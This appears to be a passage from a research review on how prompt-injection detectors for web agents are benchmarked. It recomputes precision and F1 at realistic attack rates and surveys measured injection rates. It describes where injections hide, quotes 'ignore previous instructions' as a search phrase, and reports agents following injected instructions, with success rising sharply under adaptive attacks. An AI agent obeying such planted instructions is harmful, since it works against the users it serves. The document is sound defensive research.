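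Liu and colleagues did not train any of these detectors on web-agent attacks for the main comparison. When they did, the benefit rarely extended beyond the attack used in training. The embedding-based text classifier, trained on half of the WASP comments, caught 90% of the other half and nothing from any other attack. The strongest text detector is also easy to mislead. After the team rewrote the WASP texts to remove explicit instructions while keeping their purpose, PromptArmor's detection rate on them fell from 70% to 36%. (The main results give 61% for the unaltered texts.)

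All these rates refer to single passages or images. A web page usually contains several passages, so the false-alarm rate per page is higher.

### BrowseSafe-Bench

To build test items that look like whole web pages, Zhang and colleagues began with 100,000 anonymised tool outputs from a commercial browser agent with millions of users to learn what such an agent reads. They took text from real websites, removed identifying details and wrapped it in newly generated HTML in one of eight styles. They then added distractors, which are harmless elements in places where attackers often hide instructions, such as HTML comments and hidden form fields. Finally, for the attack pages only, they inserted an injection or had a language model work one into the visible text.

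The benchmark has 14,719 pages, of which 3,680 form the test set. The test set covers eleven attack types with between 142 and 184 pages each, which add up to 1,835 attacks. The breakdowns by placement and by wording give the same total. The other 1,845 test pages are benign. Chen and colleagues count 7,297 attacks in the whole collection, including the training pages, or 49.6% of the pages.

Zhang and colleagues report precision, detection rate and F1 but no false-alarm rates. Since the class counts are known, one can recover the false-alarm rate by solving the precision formula for it:

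FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) / precision × π / (1 − π)

The classes are almost equal in size, so the last factor is 0.995 and has little effect. The right-hand column below comes from this formula. The balanced accuracies that Zhang and colleagues also publish imply the same rates to within half a percentage point.

| Detector | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
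| BrowseSafe (fine-tuned) | 97.8% | 84.1% | 90.4% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest reasoning | 93.5% | 80.1% | 86.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 93.0% | 79.2% | 85.5% | 5.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 76.0% | 86.6% | 81.0% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, medium reasoning | 99.4% | 66.4% | 79.6% | 0.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 98.3% | 22.1% | 36.0% | 0.4% |

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BrowseSafe on the 11,039 training pages. They report evaluating it at a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, but its published precision implies nearly twice that rate on the test pages. They may have chosen the threshold using other data. The difference barely changes the F1 score of 90.4%, but when attacks are rare, it nearly halves the odds that an alarm is real.

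The rows for Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard, an openly available safety classifier from OpenAI, show how detections and false alarms affect F1 on a balanced set. Haiku catches 20 more of every 100 attacks and wrongly flags 27 more of every 100 benign pages. Its F1 is slightly higher, although its false-alarm rate is roughly 70 times as high. With equal classes, one additional detection raises F1 by about as much as one additional false alarm lowers it, or a little more. On a site where benign pages outnumber attacks a thousand to one, Haiku would raise about 1,350 more false alarms for each additional attack it caught.

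Sonnet declined to answer on 669 of the 3,680 pages, and Zhang and colleagues count these refusals as alarms in its figures.

They also trained versions of BrowseSafe on part of the data to test it on unfamiliar pages. F1 was 93.5% on websites absent from training, higher than the 90.5% on the ordinary split, but fell to 86.3% on unfamiliar attack types and 78.8% on unfamiliar placements. Placement also affects the other models' scores. Averaged over more than 20 of them, balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the share of benign pages left alone) is about 92% for attacks in data attributes, which visitors never see, and 75% for attacks in most rewritten paragraphs. About 43% of the test attacks are in such hidden places, compared with 6% in BrowseSafe++, so a detector that is good at finding hidden text has an advantage on the older benchmark.

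### BrowseSafe++

Chen and colleagues doubted that invented injections resemble real ones, so they built 83% of their 38,675 attack pages around injections from live websites. They asked three models, twice each, whether a captured page contained an injection, and kept the page if at least four of the six answers were yes. A language model then replaced names, addresses and other sensitive details on each page but left the injection unchanged. Human reviewers inspected about a tenth of the rewritten pages.

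Each attack page has a control, the same page without the injection, so attacks make up exactly half of the collection. Making attacks rarer would require adding unpaired benign pages or removing attack pages.

The pairs correct a common weakness of test sets. If attack pages come from forums and benign pages from news sites, a detector can score well by recognising forums. A detector that responds only to topic, layout or writing style gives the same result for both copies of a paired page, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate and its likelihood ratio is 1. The page's legitimate instructions also appear in both copies, so flagging them does not improve a detector's score.

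Even with pairing, a detector could in principle learn to flag any out-of-place paragraph, whether or not it is an attack, because the control page has no passage in place of the injection.

Chen and colleagues set aside 9,175 pairs, or 18,350 pages, for testing. They gave sixteen general or commercial models a written policy for recognising injections and compared them with their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. The HTML results for some of these models are below. Because the test set has equal numbers of malicious and benign pages, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign pages not flagged, so the detection rate is 2 × accuracy − 1 + false-alarm rate.

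| Detector | F1 | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29% | 98.30% | 1.35% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55% | 91.10% | 14.32% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32% | 88.32% | 20.99% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22% | 86.80% | 25.32% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50% | 88.03% | 4.03% | about 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90% | 65.45% | 66.92% | 98% |
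| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76% | 54.75% | 1.41% | about 11% |

Most of these models catch nearly all the attacks but differ in how often they raise false alarms. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flags one benign page in seven and Sonnet 5 one in four, although the policy was to prefer the label "safe" unless malicious intent was clear. Opus 5.5 misses about a fifth of the attacks, so its F1 is five points below GPT-6 Astra's, but it raises fewer than a third as many false alarms. Which of these two is the better detector depends on how common attacks are.

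BrowseSafe-Guard leads, but it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection and the prompted models were not. It also performs worse on formats other than HTML. Its false-alarm rate is 7.40% on Markdown and 5.77% on accessibility trees, with F1 near 93% on both. The separate screenshot version has an F1 of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 6.08%. A stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate on HTML to 0.83% with almost no loss of F1, but on Markdown, lowering it to 0.88% reduces F1 to 90.58%.

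A detector's refusals can change the class mix during a test. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones, so attacks made up only about 41% of the pages it did classify. Its F1 of 90.44% and false-alarm rate of 6.53% cover only those pages. If refusals count as alarms, F1 falls to 86.56% and the false-alarm rate rises to 23.57%. These second figures apply to an operator whose system blocks a page whenever the detector fails to answer.

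### WebAgentGuard and WARD

The *WebAgentGuard* test set is the most artificial of the five. Chen, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 write web pages on 164 topics in 230 visual styles, from "banking" to "dragon medieval". To create the attacks, they inserted instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training models to follow instructions, at random positions. The detector receives the page's visible text, a screenshot and the user's request, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

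On 500 attacks and 500 benign pages of this kind, the larger version of WebAgentGuard caught 492 attacks and raised no false alarms, for an F1 of 99.19%. The smaller one caught 484 and raised two. Chen, Cao and colleagues also placed pop-up attacks on heavily visited real websites. They do not state what share of this second set is attacks, but one can infer it from a detector with a precision of exactly 50%. Such a detector raises as many false alarms as it catches attacks, so the number of items it classifies correctly equals the number of benign items, and its accuracy equals the benign share. Two detectors in the comparison have this precision, and both have an accuracy of 52%, so about 48% of the items are attacks. On this set, the larger WebAgentGuard has a detection rate of 90.18% and a precision of 91.31%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 8%.

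Cao and colleagues then ran WebAgentGuard on the pages that agents encountered during 802 ordinary tasks in WebArena, a research environment with imitation shops, forums and other sites. They assumed that all of this content was benign, so any flag was a false alarm. With GPT-4o as the agent, the detector flagged about a thousand of 7,605 steps (13%), although it had raised no false alarms on 500 synthetic pages.

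WARD is the later team's replacement for it. An agent collected the data by browsing real websites and 20 imitation platforms for email, messaging, shopping and similar uses. For each page, a language model then wrote an attack to insert in a place such as a pop-up or a comment, and a harmless message for the same kind of place. The benign version of a page therefore also has an insertion, which addresses the gap in BrowseSafe++'s controls. The test set uses 50 websites and six platforms absent from the training data. Half its items are attacks, as shown by the accuracy of exactly 50% for detectors that flag nothing.

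The smaller WARD model catches 99.60% of the attacks with a precision of 99.07%. The implied false-alarm rate is 0.9% on the benchmark, compared with 0.26% on the WebArena steps with GPT-4o. The benchmark's benign items are harder than those of ordinary tasks, whereas for WebAgentGuard they were easier.

Cao and colleagues also ran several detectors with published scores on other benchmarks on WARD-Test, and some did much worse there. PromptArmor has a false-alarm rate of 0.11% on WAInjectBench's passages, but its precision and detection rate on WARD-Test imply a false-alarm rate of 45%. For DataSentinel, the rate rises from 1.1% to 30%. BrowseSafe catches 84% of the attacks on BrowseSafe-Bench and 19% on WARD-Test.

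These comparisons are not entirely fair. Some WARD attacks appear only in the screenshot, which a text detector cannot read, and WARD's test items are whole pages, while WAInjectBench uses short passages. PromptArmor's results also depend on the model behind it, because it is a prompting method, and the team was promoting its own detector. But the ratio of attacks to benign items cannot explain any of the differences. Changing the test pages can alter a false-alarm rate by a factor of several hundred, far more than detectors usually differ on a single benchmark.

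### Why designers include so many attacks

These teams made their choices for practical and mostly good reasons. None of the teams suggests that half of all web pages contain an attack.

The precision of a measured detection rate depends on the number of attacks in the test. In Liu and colleagues' test, PromptArmor catches 61% of 84 WASP comments, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 71%. With so few samples, a ten-point difference between two detectors could easily be chance. Designers also need many attacks because they want separate results for each type of attack, hiding place and style of wording. Even BrowseSafe-Bench has only 15 attacks in page footers and two in table cells. If it had included one attack for every 1,000 of its 1,845 benign pages, the whole test set would have contained about two attacks.

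The alternative is to keep the attacks and add benign pages, which gets expensive. Chen and colleagues put the cost of screening 1,000 pages with a frontier model at $19 to $181, depending on the model, so their 18,350 test pages cost between about $350 and $3,300 per model and page format. Test pages with the same 9,175 attacks at a rate of one in 1,000 would number more than nine million and cost between $170,000 and $1.7 million.

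Training is probably another reason. A classifier trained on one attack among thousands of benign pages can reduce its errors almost to zero by never raising an alarm, so developers prefer to train on similar numbers of both. WARD's main training set, for example, has 86,783 attacks and 90,802 benign samples. The data for BrowseSafe-Bench, BrowseSafe++ and WebAgentGuard each began as one collection that the designers split into training and test sets, so the test set kept the same mix.

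Equal classes also make accuracy easier to compare at a glance. If one example in 1,000 were an attack, a program that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%, and every serious detector would score either below that or between 99.9% and 100%.

A test set with many attacks is therefore a sensible, efficient way to measure detection and false-alarm rates. Summarising the results as precision, accuracy or F1 is a problem, because all three depend on the proportion of attacks in the test set. If the class counts are known, readers can at least work out both rates from the reported scores, as in the tables above.

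Two popular tests, VPI-Bench and the EIA samples, contain no benign items. Both Singapore teams use them to show that their detectors work on unfamiliar attacks. These tests can measure only the detection rate, so a program that flags every page would score 100%.

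## How often web agents meet injected pages

Benchmarks can't be used to estimate the attack rate π, because their designers choose how many attacks to include. Researchers who build detectors usually assume that π is small. Liu writes that a system screening every tool output handles far more benign outputs than injected ones, and *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) also assumes that benign traffic far outweighs attacks, but neither gives a number.

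Since late 2025, researchers have counted injections on the public web, on GitHub and in the logs of a commercial browser agent. The agent's logs are the most relevant, but the number needed to turn their injection count into a rate is missing.

### Counts from public pages

Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They checked 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and found matches on 20,350 pages. Many of these were tutorials or news articles that only quote an injection, so the team reviewed the matches by hand, reviewing pages with the same text as a group. They kept the pages with text that functions as an instruction to an AI system, which left 9,676 pages on 285 hosts, or about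 eight in every million pages searched.

Google ran a similar search on several monthly releases of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched the pages for patterns, had Gemini classify the matches and then reviewed the results by hand. In April 2026 they reported that malicious injections had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They did not report how many they had found, so the share of pages with malicious injections can't be calculated.

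In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. Many projects there use AI agents to sort and answer these posts. The researchers looked only for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to agents, mostly HTML comments. They found 4.9 million items with hidden text, which two language models in sequence narrowed to 13,141. They then removed text that GitHub had copied from the projects' own templates and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They found 2,281 with hidden text meant for AI agents, of which only 43 were attacks.

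| Source | Items examined | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and Acharya | 1.2 billion web pages | any instruction to an AI system | 8 per million |
| Khodayari and Acharya | 24.8 million hosts | a host with at least one such page | 11 per million |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub items | any hidden text for AI agents | 16 per million |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub items | a hidden attack on someone else's agent | 0.3 per million |

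Nakibly and Babo give a rate of 13 per million for the web. That figure counts injections rather than pages containing them, and it includes injections that came from two other search services rather than from the 1.2 billion pages.

An agent could meet injected pages less or more often than the crawl did. About 45% of the injections in the crawl are in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page. These injections do not reach an agent that works from the HTML, the accessibility tree or a screenshot. Injections are also rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains, where agents presumably spend much of their time.

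However, Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and most social media, and a list of phrases misses unusual wordings, most other languages and all images. The list mostly contained commands to ignore instructions, take on a new role or reveal the model's context. In BrowseSafe++, the attack types closest to these make up only 39% of the attack pages. If the web has a similar mix, the list missed roughly three injections in five and the true rate is nearer 20 pages per million. A site can also show an injection only to visitors it recognises as AI agents, which hides it from ordinary crawlers.

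### What one browser agent's logs contain

Chen and colleagues avoided most of these problems by collecting the injections for BrowseSafe++ from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. The agent screens pages with a classifier built on a language model and 25 regular expressions (patterns that match particular wordings). The team took every page the classifier had flagged and a sample of up to 3,000 pattern matches a day.

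| Stage | Pages |
|---|---|
| Classifier flags | about 603,000 |
| Classifier flags and pattern matches together | 1,152,315 |
| Without duplicates | 1,092,957 |
| At least four of six model votes for "injection" | 58,036 |
| Production pages in the finished benchmark | 32,187 |

The last step applied privacy and quality checks, so the 58,036 pages are the best available count of injections. They make up 5.3% of the pages that went to the vote.

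It is tempting to read 5.3% as the precision of the agent's classifier, but nearly half of the candidates came from the pattern matches, and the classifier may never have flagged those. The vote also sets a stricter standard than a single flag, because at least two of the three models had to agree that the page contained an instruction trying to redirect an agent from its task. (The vote was not too strict for blatant cases, since all 7,297 invented attacks from the older BrowseSafe collection passed it.)

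Even if every confirmed page had come from the classifier, only 58,036 of its 603,000 flags would have been correct by the standard of the vote, which puts an upper limit of just under 10% on its precision. The limit could be closer to 11%, depending on how many of the duplicates were classifier flags. At least eight of every nine flags were therefore false alarms by that standard, and the real share is probably higher.

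The vote may overcount injected pages, because no person reviewed all 58,036 pages. On GitHub, where people did check everything, only 32 of the 1,019 items that the second language model had labelled as attacks were attacks. Most of the others contained text that was not aimed at another party's agent, such as notes to human editors or text that a project had written for its own agents.

Calculating π requires dividing the number of injected pages by the number of pages the agent read. Chen and colleagues do not report how many pages the agent read, either in their account of the collection or in the data appendices. They break down the injections by website type, language and quarter, but these breakdowns cover only pages that already looked suspicious.

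It is still possible to get a rough idea of π by running Bayes' theorem backwards. Solving its odds form for the prior odds gives

π / (1 − π) = odds after an alarm × FPR / TPR

Given the limit on precision, the odds that an alarm is correct are at most 58,036 to 545,000, or about 1 to 9.4. The classifier's error rates are unpublished, so suppose it detects 84% of attacks, as the older BrowseSafe detector does on its benchmark. The false-alarm rate then determines both π and how many pages the agent must have read for the classifier to raise 545,000 false alarms.

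| Assumed false-alarm rate | Pages the agent read | Upper estimate of π |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 million | 1 in 790 |
| 0.1% | 550 million | 1 in 7,900 |
| 0.01% | 5.5 billion | 1 in 79,000 |

The row for 1% implies that the agent read about 140,000 pages a day. The agent that supplied the data for BrowseSafe had millions of users, and a single complicated task can take hundreds of steps, so this figure seems low if it is the same agent. The lower rows look more plausible, though this is only a guess about traffic. The estimate also assumes that the classifier catches most injections. If it caught only a fifth of them, π would be about four times as high in every row.

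### An injection that is present, aimed at the agent, or effective

The counts above mostly cover any injection present on a page, whatever its purpose. Of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and Acharya collected from all their sources, 8,469 are meant to spoil an AI system's output, for instance by demanding random numbers. Another 4,093 tell AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, which poses little risk to a user whose agent is booking a flight. A further 3,096 are meant to expose bots, often by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word, and only 13 are meant to extract data. These counts overlap because some injections have more than one purpose.

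Even a clearly malicious page may target a different kind of system from the agent that opens it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contains 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. A shopping agent that opens the page has met an injection, but the instructions don't apply to it because it doesn't review ads.

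π falls steeply as the definition narrows. An attacker who can only post on someone else's site is one of the main threats to web agents, yet Khodayari and Acharya found injections in comments and similar user posts on just 127 pages, about one in nine million. (Another 2,058 pages had injections in job advertisements, marketplace listings and other content that outsiders publish through a platform.) Nakibly and Babo define an attack by its victim. A project that tells its own agent to skip a bug report is configuring the agent, while an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it. This distinction alone reduces the GitHub rate by a factor of 53.

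The narrowest definition counts only injections that would work. Chen and colleagues tested agents built on seven models on 1,024 tasks from BrowseSafe++, replaying the injections unchanged. About a sixth of the injections in BrowseSafe++ are invented. The attacks succeeded least often with GPT-5.5, on five tasks (0.49%), and most often with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on 41 (4.00%). When Khodayari and Acharya asked 13 models to summarise injected pages, the models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). On GitHub, the smallest of five models carried out eight of the 43 attacks, and the other four models carried out none. If one page in 100,000 has an injection and 2% of injections work, an agent meets a working injection on one page in five million.

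These success rates depend a lot on what counts as success. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had a judge look for any attempt to follow the injected instruction, even a partial or failed one. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 5 followed at least 20% of the injections, whereas the attacker fully reached the goal on 2% of tasks. The tests differ in other ways too, but those differences probably don't explain all of a tenfold gap.

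Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker keeps trying. The team's attack program started with the original injection and revised it in response to the agent's behaviour. With up to 64 attempts at each task, its success rate rose to between 31% and 95%, depending on the agent. Detection rates measured on fixed attacks likewise overstate how well a detector performs against attackers who adapt.

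Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, think that a defence should distinguish injections that would work from those that are merely present. They count rejecting an input as over-refusal if the model would have ignored the injection, because the user loses a task that the model would have completed correctly. An operator might reply that a failed attack is still worth knowing about, and that nobody can be sure in advance which attacks will fail.

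For calculating precision, the matching π is the share of pages that contain an injection, because the benchmarks count such pages as attacks whether or not any model would obey the injection, and their detection rates refer to these pages. Someone who counts only effective injections as attacks also needs a detection rate for effective injections, and must treat alarms on all others as false.

### Why there is no single attack rate

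The average rate across the whole web is a poor guide to what most agents will meet, because injections cluster on certain sites. The 9,676 injected pages in the crawl belong to only 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each, and some hosts repeat a single injection on hundreds of pages. An agent working on one of these sites may see the same injection on every page. Injections are most common on domains ranked between 100,000th and one millionth in popularity. Job listing, shopping and web hosting sites have higher rates, even among some of the more popular sites, while banking and air travel sites have comparatively low rates.

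The user's occupation affects the rate even more. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-Based Resume Screening* (2026), which Nakibly and Babo cite, found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés. A recruiter's agent that reads 100 résumés a day would meet about one injected résumé a day on average. At the crawl's rate, an agent that reads 100 random web pages a day would meet an injected page about once every three and a half years.

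The rate also changes over time. On GitHub, hidden text for AI agents rose in four months from 7.0 to 15.4 items per million new bug reports and code changes. Most of that growth came from projects coordinating their own agents, so it is not evidence of more attacks. Chen and colleagues counted 13,500 new injections in the browser agent's logs in the last quarter of 2025 and 4,281 in the next quarter. Sampling may explain part of the drop, and they counted each injection only in the quarter when it first appeared.

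Unlike disease prevalence in the medical version of the problem, the rate of injected pages can respond to the detector, because attackers choose how many injections to plant and where. Planting one takes almost no effort. A single GitHub account filed the same bait report in eleven of its own repositories, asking any agent that picked it up to promote the account. Those reports make up a quarter of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, so one account raised the measured rate by a third.

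Attackers also pick their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in repositories of six large technology organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and nine named the tools or output fields of the specific agent they targeted. For a web agent that reads email, the equivalent is a message to one chosen user. If the agent reads 50 messages in a day and one of them is such an attack, the user's attack rate that day is 2%, even if the average over a million users hardly changes. An operator who knows only the average would expect nearly every alarm in that inbox to be false.

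### The range that the evidence allows

For a general-purpose web agent, π probably lies between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 if any injection on the page counts as an attack. The crawl supports the lower end because its count of eight pages per million is too low, although many of those injections are in places that agents do not read. The upper end comes from the browser agent's logs and the assumption that its classifier wrongly flags about 1% of benign pages. Axelsson's assumed rate of one in 50,000 for intrusions happens to fall within this range.

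The only measured rate of attacks on other people's agents is GitHub's, about one in three million, which excludes all attacks in visible text. π can be much higher where many people have something to gain from misleading an AI system, as in résumé screening, where it is about one in 100. The evidence sets no upper limit on π for a user whom an attacker has singled out.

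## Benchmark scores recomputed at low attack rates

Axelsson's formula calculates precision, the share of alarms that are real, from the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the attack rate. The first two come from the benchmarks. Counts of injections in real use suggest an attack rate between one page in 100,000 and one in 1,000 for a general-purpose web agent. On BrowseSafe-Guard's own test set, where half the pages are attacks, 99% of the detector's alarms are real. If one page in 1,000 were an attack, about 7% of its alarms would be real.

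### Which measures depend on the attack rate

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, sorted 22 common measures by whether they change when only the share of positives changes. To check the sorting, they held the detection and false-alarm rates constant and computed all 22 with 10% positives and again with 1%. Eleven of the 22 changed. The table shows some of the 22 measures for BrowseSafe-Guard on HTML pages.

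| Measure | Half of pages are attacks | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.35% | 1.35% | 1.35% |
| Detection rate divided by false-alarm rate | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Precision | 98.6% | 42% | 6.8% |
| F1 | 98.3% | 59% | 13% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

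The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's labels. Some researchers prefer it to F1 because it uses all four cells of the table of outcomes, but it also falls as the attack rate falls.

The area under the precision-recall curve also changes with the attack rate, and is about equal to it when scores are assigned at random. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested several injection detectors on a mixture in which 88.2% of the items were attacks, so random scores would give an area of about 0.88. The paper warns that the high areas it reports partly reflect this mixture. With thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks.

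Calibration error, a popular measure of how far a detector's scores are from true probabilities, even improves as attacks become rarer. Testers group the items by score, compare each group's average score with its actual share of attacks, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Biswas (2026) proves in *Confidently Wrong* that attacks which a detector confidently misses can add no more to this error than their share of all the items. Prompt Guard 2, tested on 60 documents with harmful injections and 778 benign ones, had a calibration error of 0.06, which looks good. On the attacks alone the error was 0.91, because the detector rated most of them as almost certainly safe, but the far more numerous benign documents kept the overall error low.

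The figures for BrowseSafe-Guard assume that only the proportions change, not the kinds of page. The detector's false-alarm rate may be well above 1.35% on help forums full of instructions, in which case the 7% figure would be too high.

### BrowseSafe++ with rarer attacks

Chen and colleagues publish each detector's accuracy and false-alarm rate, which together give its detection rate (2 × accuracy − 1 + false-alarm rate, as before). The precisions below are calculated from these rates, not measured on real traffic.

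| Detector (HTML) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 50% attacks | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 97.2% | 0.83% | 99% | 54% | 10% | 1.2% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% | 1.35% | 99% | 42% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.03% | 95% | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 11% | 1.41% | 89% | 7% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
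| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.32% | 87% | 6% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 20.99% | 82% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 25.32% | 80% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.8% | 66.92% | 59% | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.015% |

The figure for Opus 5.5 is approximate because the model gave no valid answer on 4% to 5% of pages, mostly due to refusals. Its published F1, accuracy and false-alarm rate are consistent only if about 48% of the pages it did answer were attacks. At that share, its detection rate would be 79.5% instead of 80.1%, a difference too small to matter here.

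Suppose an agent reads 100,000 pages and 100 of them contain an attack. BrowseSafe-Guard flags 98 of the attacks and about 1,350 harmless pages, so roughly one alarm in 15 is real. GPT-6 Astra flags 97 attacks and about 14,300 harmless pages. At lower attack rates, precision falls almost in proportion to the attack rate. With one attack in 100,000 pages, BrowseSafe-Guard would raise about 1,400 false alarms for each real one.

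If one page in 1,000 contains an attack, the false-alarm rate must be just under 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. The lowest rate in the table, from BrowseSafe-Guard with the stricter threshold, is more than eight times too high. If one page in 100,000 contains an attack, it is about 850 times too high. Several of the intrusion detectors that Axelsson compared had false-alarm rates that were too high by similar margins.

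### Why the best F1 can belong to the less precise detector

GPT-6 Astra's F1 on the balanced test set is five points higher than Opus 5.5's, so a developer who chooses between them by F1 would pick GPT-6 Astra. But when one page in 1,000 contains an attack, an alarm from Opus 5.5 is about three times as likely to be real as one from GPT-6 Astra.

Opus is ahead on precision at every attack rate, including 50%, because its likelihood ratio (detection rate divided by false-alarm rate) is about 20 and GPT-6 Astra's is 6.7. What can change with the attack rate is the order by F1. An equivalent of a formula in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) shows why:

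F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR × (1 − π) / π)

The factor (1 − π) / π is the number of benign items per attack. On a balanced set it is 1, so an extra percentage point of false alarms lowers F1 only slightly. With one attack in 1,000 it is 999, and F1 depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. The order of these two detectors by F1 reverses when attacks make up about 31% of the pages. At the 27% in WAInjectBench's text set, Opus would have had the higher F1 with the same two rates.

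Whether Opus or GPT-6 Astra is the better detector depends on how much harm an attack does. GPT-6 Astra catches 16 more of every 100 attacks, but at one attack in 1,000 pages, it raises about 625 extra false alarms for each extra attack it catches. Precision alone is also a poor basis for choosing a detector, because Llama 3.1 8B has higher precision than GPT-6 Astra but misses nearly nine in ten attacks.

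Two detectors with nearly the same F1 can also differ widely in the share of their alarms that are real when attacks are rare. On WARD-Test, Cao and colleagues report an F1 of 95.33% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 95.32% for Gemma 4 31B. GPT-5.4 Mini catches 96.6% of attacks and wrongly flags 6.1% of benign pages, while Gemma catches 91.7% and wrongly flags 0.7%. At one attack in 1,000 pages, 1.6% of GPT-5.4 Mini's alarms would be real, compared with 12% of Gemma's.

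An F1 score alone is almost no guide to precision at low attack rates. On a balanced set, a detector that catches 82% of attacks and never raises a false alarm has an F1 of 90%, and so does one that catches every attack but flags 22% of benign pages. At one attack in 1,000 pages, the first detector's precision is still 100%, while the second's falls to 0.45%.

F1 does more damage when developers use it to set a threshold. The text version of BrowseSafe-Guard has two published thresholds for pages in Markdown:

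| BrowseSafe-Guard on Markdown | F1 on the balanced set | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 1% attacks | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 93.3% | 93.8% | 7.40% | 11% | 1.3% |
| Stricter threshold | 90.6% | 83.5% | 0.88% | 49% | 8.7% |

A developer who maximises F1 on the balanced set would prefer the main threshold. On sites where one page in 100 is an attack, that choice gives up a detector whose alarms are right about half the time for one whose alarms are right about one time in nine. (At the main threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard's precision on Markdown is even lower than that of Opus 5.5, which trails it by eight points of F1.)

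*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) makes a similar criticism based on tests on long documents: "F1 at a fixed threshold therefore measures threshold placement, not detection quality." The paper's detector splits a document into windows and flags the document if it flags any window. Its AUROC stays at 0.998 for documents of 2,000 words, but the false-alarm rate at the default threshold rises with length because each extra window adds another chance of error. With an error rate of 1% per window, a 2,000-word document of 402 windows would set off a false alarm 98% of the time if the errors were independent. Overlapping windows share text, so their errors are probably not independent and the real figure should be lower. BrowseSafe-Guard also gives a page its highest window score, so its threshold also needs to be set with page length in mind.

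### The same effect in detectors that read tool calls

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, recalculated scores in this way for detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls after a session ends and judge whether an injection took control of the agent. These detectors don't screen web pages.

In searches up to September 2026, the team found eleven evaluations of such detectors by other researchers. In test sets that contained both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the data, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four reported a measure that does not depend on a threshold. The searches were not a systematic review and may have missed some work, but the range of shares resembles that of the web-agent benchmarks, 27% to 68%.

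For their own experiments, Abbasi and colleagues mainly used AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions involving email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Their test set has 831 hijacked sessions, 600 ordinary benign ones and 225 hard negatives, so about half are attacks. They set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data, measured its detection and false-alarm rates on the test sessions, and computed precision at lower attack rates with the formula Axelsson used.

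| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% | Alarms per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on behaviour (session length, length of tool outputs and similar) | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Regression on behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Small neural network reading the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
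| Regression on the words in the session | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

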